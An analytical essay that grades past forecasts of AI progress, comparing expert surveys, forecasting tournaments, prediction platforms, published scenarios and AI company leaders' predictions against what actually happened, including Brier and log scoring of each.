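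| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not by then | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | 2019, or not at all | Disputed |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | Not by then | Late |
| Look up simple facts better than an expert | 2023 | 2023 | On time |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | On time |
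| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | On time |
| Handle telephone banking as well as staff do | 2024 | Unclear | Disputed |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2021 | Early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by then | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Early |
| Read text aloud as well as a voice actor | 2025 | 2023 or later | Disputed |
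| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2023 | Early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | Early |
| Answer questions that have no agreed answer | 2026 | 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | Early |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2060 | 2026 | Early |

Of the 16 tasks that have come due, five arrived early, four on time and four late, and three are disputed. That record is fairly balanced, and much better than the carmakers' record on their promises. The two mathematical tasks don't belong in that count, because a task forecast for 2050 could be counted today only if it arrived early, but errors of 25 and 34 years are too large to ignore. Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems, but the theorems seem to have come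 first.

The milestones that arrived earlier than predicted were all software, and most involved language, code or mathematics. Two of the four late ones require a robot with good hands. By 2024 robots could fold laundry, but not as fast as a shop assistant. This pattern conflicts with Frey and Osborne's assumption that manual dexterity and creativity were comparable obstacles to automation.

Whether some of the forecasts were right depends on how the survey questions were worded. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but DeepMind never showed that it could beat the very best half the time. Pluribus beat poker professionals at six-player tables, not in a tournament with thousands of entrants. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the richest laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Nobody knows whether playing Angry Birds was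 feasible in that sense in 2019, because the richest laboratories weren't trying.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the same survey in March 2023. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. To test whether they had consistently predicted milestones too early or too late, he multiplied and divided every forecast wait by 1.5, so that a six-year wait became nine years or four. The score worsened to 0.26 with the longer waits and 0.29 with the shorter ones.

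Levermore calls this a fairly good job, and the experts' dates were about right on average. But guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the experts were only slightly better than that at telling which tasks would come first. The score is also sensitive to a few verdicts. It was 0.19 until Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, including StarCraft. He adds that accuracy on these near-term tasks may be a poor guide to accuracy on longer-term questions, and the results in mathematics since then support this.

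The 2023 survey included some new tasks, and its forecasts are starting to look too slow. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, or fine-tune a language model, without further human help. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. If those who replied were unusually excited or worried about advanced AI, the results would misrepresent the field.

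An earlier survey had this problem. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got a median forecast of 2040 to 2050 for a less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), also had the highest response rate.

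Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that those at a meeting on human-level AI expected faster progress on every question. The survey's median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of paid human tasks and would be able to automate 40% within five years. That forecast was for 2023, but it is almost impossible to score because nobody counts all the tasks that people are paid to do.

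AI Impacts has taken more care. It writes to every author it can find, and its invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress. For its 2023 survey, it also looked up people who hadn't replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee.

Neither difference seems to affect the HLMI date much, since forecasts hardly vary with citations or seniority. Geography matters more. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was smaller in 2023, but people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, so a representative survey would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

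Enthusiasts don't appear to dominate among respondents, since only 7.6% of them in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive. But that also means most of the forecasts come from people who haven't studied the question closely.

### Knowing the field and forecasting it

The organisers admit that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace sees little reason to think that the forecasts are "highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

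In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave two reasons for optimism about expert forecasts. Progress in many technologies is steadier than individual breakthroughs, so people who know the trends can extend them, and averaging many forecasts cancels some of the individual errors. The graded milestones support both points, but only for tasks up to about ten years away. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that most of the field shares, as the Putnam forecast shows.

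Expertise in AI also doesn't cover everything the surveys ask about. A machine-learning researcher may know how quickly speech recognition is improving without knowing much about surgery or retail. The answers about full automation depend heavily on knowledge of fields like these, and they are the least stable in the survey.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP, its expert panel, to fix several of these problems. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. Murphy and colleagues explain that the aim is to learn both what people believe about AI and why.

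The four professions had similar expectations. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. LEAP therefore gives little support to the common belief that economists are sceptics and company staff are optimists. Disagreements within each profession were much larger. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

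LEAP's best-known mistake was in its question on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. The organisers reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In November 2025, Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these figures were predicted shares of the panel's votes, not probabilities.

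The institute fully corrected its report and its announcement within two weeks. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The organisers still don't have the probabilities they wanted, because they never asked for them. The error affects only this question in LEAP.

### LEAP's first tests

The fourth round, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

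One reader objected that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the leap in ability was smaller than the scores suggest. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the forecast was still wrong because it was about the best single score.

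The eighth round, in April and May 2026, had a similar result. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

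Experts thought AI models would probably take until 2030 to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while superforecasters said 2028. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may not have succeeded 80% of the time, but the experts' forecast already looks too late.

The same round included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms most top professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost. Because panelists may disagree about when that has happened, they forecast when most of the panel would agree that it had. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

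The condition "if it happens" is easy to overlook. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only 40%. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so their unconditional probability would reach 50% somewhere around 2057.

That is about ten years later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, although HLMI is much harder to achieve because it includes physical work and must be cheaper than people. The LEAP experts therefore seem more cautious than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, despite having seen two and a half more years of progress. But between the first round and the eighth, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

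LEAP has no published accuracy record yet. The organisers expected several questions to resolve by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute gave no Brier scores when it presented the eighth round. Forecasts were too low on the two benchmarks with early results, but both concern programming, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. The panel's ride-hailing forecast, however, looks too high, which suggests that the experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve but not how quickly it would be deployed.

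## How did superforecasters and AI specialists do on AI progress?

LEAP has no accuracy record yet, but an older contest run by the same institute does. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions over the same months, which makes the comparison fairer than most. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the specialists.

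### Who took part in XPT

Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Between June and October 2022 they made forecasts alone, then joined teams, read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges that few people changed their minds.

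The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. The institute approached organisations that work on existential risk as well as university departments and laboratories. In the full results, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). The AI specialists who stayed were probably more interested in rapid progress than the average AI researcher, which may have helped them forecast AI progress.

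### Too slow on all four AI results

Three of the four AI questions were about language models' scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to what happened.

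| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. An unbiased forecaster would guess too low on some questions and too high on others, so these probabilities would average about 50%. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was nearly right.

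The Olympiad was the biggest surprise, and it shows how differently the two scoring rules treat a long shot that comes in.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Always undecided | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both groups did far worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The experts' Brier score was only slightly better than the superforecasters', because both were close to the maximum penalty of 1. The log score has no maximum penalty, and by that measure the superforecasters' penalty was about one and a half times the experts'.

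One such result doesn't prove that either forecast was unreasonable, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. By either rule, the superforecasters' figure was better if the true chance in 2022 of a gold was below about 5%, and the experts' figure was better if it was above that. Nobody can know the true chance, but the three benchmark forecasts all missed in the same direction, so both groups were probably underestimating the technology. The four results are so closely related, though, that together they are little more evidence than one.

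### Why the two groups tied overall

The specialists' advantage on AI disappeared when the institute counted all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Climate technology helps explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

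In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The specialists were different people in each field, but the pattern fits the idea that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. A reader in 2022 who always trusted the specialists, or always the superforecasters, would have gained nothing overall.

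Both groups did know more than the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants still scored worse than two crude rules, "nothing changes" and trend extrapolation. This can happen under Brier scoring even if the rule is wrong in principle. If an event has a true chance of 3%, a rule that gives it no chance has an expected score of 0.030, while a thoughtful person who says 15% has a worse expected score of 0.044. Many of XPT's questions were about unlikely events like this, and the events didn't happen. On slow-moving quantities, the last known value was already nearly right, so most people's adjustments only added noise.

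Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. The evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Because most participants made the same error on AI, taking the median didn't correct it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

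The institute had hoped that the early results would also help settle a much larger disagreement, about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The median expert in XPT gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. If the people who were more accurate about 2024 had also been more or less worried about 2100 than the others, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

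The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most likely reason is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two people both give a median forecast of 75% for next year's score on the MATH benchmark, the actual score can't show which of them is right about extinction. They disagree about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which none of the 38 questions tested.

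XPT also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, and the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and most of those other forecasters in 2022 turned out to be wrong about the Olympiad.

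The next set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom's opinion is an unusual thing to forecast, but using it means the question can be settled.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

XPT's questions about MATH and MMLU covered only 2024 and 2030. In August 2021, before XPT began, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. Hypermind is a platform that gives prizes for accurate forecasts.

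The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and didn't expect 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva model had reached 50.3% by that June. Their forecast for MMLU was also much too low. On two vision benchmarks, their forecasts were within four percentage points of the results, one too high and one too low.

Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The accuracy of a forecast for a single date can depend on this kind of luck, which is one more reason to ask for a full probability distribution. But the Hypermind distribution for MATH put almost no weight on scores near 50%, so it was poor even allowing for the timing.

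Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters. After the 2022 results he published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023) compared them with everyone else's. The best MATH score by the deadline was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both results were near the middle of what he expected. Metaculus's forecasts from the same day were similar and, he judged, slightly better.

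Hypermind did worst this time, even though its forecasters had an extra month and could read what Steinhardt had published. Its MATH forecast was good, but its July 2022 median for MMLU was only 72.5%. Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%. The actual MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's range. A participant in both Hypermind and XPT blamed less-informed traders and an awkward tool for entering distributions. This participant stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

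In 2023, Steinhardt couldn't yet check the XPT's forecasts for 2024 against actual results, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast instead. For each XPT group, he took the score that the group had given a 5% chance of being exceeded, and found the probability of exceeding it under Metaculus's forecast.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
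| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast compared |

All of these figures should be near 5%. The superforecasters' initial forecasts were also worse. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, though Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They may not have had time to look for recent results. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, and the XPT had many questions.

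Steinhardt's final ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, on two benchmarks, and used one of his competitors as the standard. Still, later results confirmed the part of the ranking that mattered most for XPT, that its AI experts beat its superforecasters on both benchmarks.

He also examined his reasoning, which hardly any forecaster does. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompting and larger models, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about 19. He had identified most of the sources but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data as well. He also overlooked that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects, for example if its developers train it on less mathematical text.

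A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He now suspects that this impression came from hallway conversations, where people put little effort into their predictions. In the XPT, the experts had to write down numbers and could win a little money. If he is right, a researcher's passing remark about AI deserves much less trust than the same person's written forecast.

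### Metaculus's wider record

Metaculus has also run many AI questions unrelated to MATH or MMLU. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 of them, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

Prieto tested for bias by checking whether results fell evenly across the forecast distributions, as often in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth, as they should if forecasts are unbiased. Over all 69 questions, the results were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign that Metaculus expected AI to move too fast or too slowly.

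When he split the questions by subject, he found that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices. These errors cancelled out in the total, so "no overall bias" is a misleading summary for anyone who wants to know how good AI will be at a task next year.

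Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the categories. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about forecasts made in the boom that followed.

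The tournament's forecasts were mediocre. On Metaculus's version of the log score, higher is better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, while the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Accuracy was no worse on questions with longer horizons or fewer forecasters, although every question had at least 25 forecasters. A mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on an earlier, smaller set of AI questions.

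When Metaculus forecasts in this tournament were too high, they tended to be far too high. In those cases, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

Prieto found that Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks, while Steinhardt praised its benchmark forecasts. Timing probably explains most of the difference. The forecasts Steinhardt praised looked only one year ahead and dated from July 2022, two weeks after Minerva had shocked people who followed the MATH benchmark. Prieto's benchmark questions included forecasts from before Minerva's release. Steinhardt also relied on only two results, and both could have turned out well by luck.

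The XPT results fit the same account. Its participants also saw Minerva, and the superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts sharply between the first stage and the last, but not by enough. Forecasters seem able to correct for a jump in a benchmark once they have seen it, but none of these groups showed much ability to predict the first jump.

Metaculus's forecasts for AGI have moved much further than its benchmark forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. If the recent forecasts are about right, the earlier ones were decades too late. Nobody can score either set yet, and the same review lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

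There is even less evidence on how well prediction markets forecast AI progress. In these markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Their general record is strong. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench, a test that compares human and AI forecasters and provides a price or forecast from an existing platform with some questions. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price or forecast they had been given. None clearly beat it, though the superforecasters' median and one AI system came close.

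But those questions cover politics, sport, finance and much else, so they don't show how accurate the prices are on AI. Hypermind's results suggest that when prizes are small and few people take part, prices can lag well behind what specialists already know.

### The AI Digest survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Respondents were much more excited about AI than XPT's superforecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

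During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores on several benchmarks. The table gives the scores after that announcement.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
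| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast for RE-Bench was that AI would score above 1, the level of a human expert's solution, within the year, and it did. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for SWE-bench and OSWorld were off by 7 and 13 percentage points, in opposite directions, and only the Cybench forecast was far off.

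The median FrontierMath forecast was right partly by luck. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so their errors offset each other. The score had jumped from 2% to about 24% in a few weeks. The earlier group underestimated progress, much as people who forecast MATH before Minerva had.

Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found two common mistakes on Cybench. Some people argued that the tasks were hard without looking at how quickly scores were rising. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at computer security contests suggests skill at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench, respondents correctly expected companies to compete for the top score, but scores stalled below 90% for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

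Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on the five benchmarks, which is close to the 80% expected, but only 58% did on revenue.

The revenue miss is the most surprising result in the survey, since the respondents were among the people most enthusiastic about AI. Part of the miss came from the question's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they were extending a trend of revenue doubling or tripling each year, but growth sped up and revenue rose almost fivefold.

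The median forecast for public concern, by contrast, was too high. The share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. A few respondents had expected more than 5%, because they thought lost jobs and safety worries would alarm the public within the year.

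AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the standard for a higher rating in all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, almost entirely because of the weapons forecast. Many respondents had argued, correctly, that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. But they hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems able to do.

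AI revenue grew faster than enthusiasts expected, while public concern about AI grew more slowly. Both are outcomes outside the laboratory, so these opposite errors complicate the pattern in Prieto's review, where forecasters expected too much of everything except benchmarks. On the benchmarks, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later (p = 0.39), much as worried and unworried participants were in XPT.

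### Forecasters who published and graded their own predictions

Three of the best-known public forecasts of AI were later graded by the people who made them. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It has graded 69 of these, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. It's hard to say whether that is good without knowing how probable each prediction was, since someone who makes bold predictions should miss about half of them.

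The most widely read of the three is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that story as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent, and nobody scored the story's predictions. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, ranked first on a forecasting platform run by the think tank RAND.

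Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029.

The individual measures behind the average varied widely. In the scenario, SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the predicted increase. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, calculates that the length of coding tasks AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as its model of the scenario implied. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of its writers pointed out in a discussion at Second Thoughts.

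A good part of the shortfall comes from one measure, how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, which is very hard to estimate. After the scenario came out, the evaluation group METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The authors then decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. They now estimate that it did not reach the level they had assumed for the start of 2025 until late that year. Their grade therefore reflects both slower progress and a correction to their starting estimate. On the AI Futures Project blog, they add that they are still very unsure how large the speed-up is.

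Lifland and his co-authors graded AI 2027 less generously than Kurzweil graded his own predictions. They estimated how far reality lagged behind the scenario and published the figure while the scenario was still famous. Lifland's own median date for AI that can do all coding work was in the early 2030s, so readers who took the scenario's title as his forecast were mistaken.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had one of the best records for 2025, placing third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, but by early March she thought her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle was much too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

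She had also named ten concrete tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being something AI could do by the end of the year, and each harder task about a 20% chance. On 13 August she graded all ten on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models whose assessments sometimes differed.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
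|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a named classic | Not done |
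| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The AI systems that reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad all failed on the hardest problem, but in July 2026 several systems got full marks. People disagree about whether AI could also write the journal paper. It had proved more than a dozen new results by that month, but several people told Cotra online that they doubted it could explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she thinks AI has essentially exceeded the forecast.

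She judged overall that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities implied that five of the ten tasks would be within reach by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrived at a steady rate. Four were within reach by mid-August, counting the disputed paper. But a difference of one task could easily be luck, and if six of the ten are done by the end of the year, her probabilities will have been quite good.

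Cotra's forecasts for 2026 erred in the opposite direction from those in *AI 2027* for 2025. The two sets covered different things. Hers included mathematics, where AI moved fastest, while *AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a speed-up that nobody could measure well. She also warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

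## How have the heads of AI companies done?

Cotra gave each of her tasks a deadline and a probability. The heads of AI companies seldom give both, and they usually forecast in interviews, where interviewers rarely ask exactly what they mean. The best known are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. A fair grader would hold them to the last date in any range they gave, read their words in the ordinary sense, and give little credit or blame when they said only that something "may" happen.

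### Amodei and 90% of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), held on 10 March, Amodei was asked how AI would affect jobs. He said AI was progressing fastest in programming. Of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all" of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build.

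The deadline for Amodei's 90% forecast was 10 September 2025, but he hadn't said whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs in general, so most listeners would have assumed he meant code written by programmers everywhere, and Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as covering "all the code produced". Amodei later defended it as a statement about Anthropic and some of the companies it works with.

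He also hadn't said whether to count only merged lines, meaning those that programmers have accepted into a company's shared code, or everything useful, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines in October 2025, a month after the deadline. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% with scripts included.

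Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged lines of code in May, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90%.

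If a "contribution" is a merged line of code, AI's share of contributions at Anthropic probably passed 90% between June and September 2026. That would be 9 to 12 months later than Amodei forecast, after a wait up to three times as long as he predicted.

But Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and another pair of figures suggests that the two counts differ. In June Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus gives an average of more than 45 times for July to September. Either output grew more than fivefold in one quarter, or the prospectus counts more kinds of code. Claude's share may have been near 90% by the autumn of 2025 on the wider count, which would make the forecast a few months late at most, but on the narrower count the forecast may not have come true yet.

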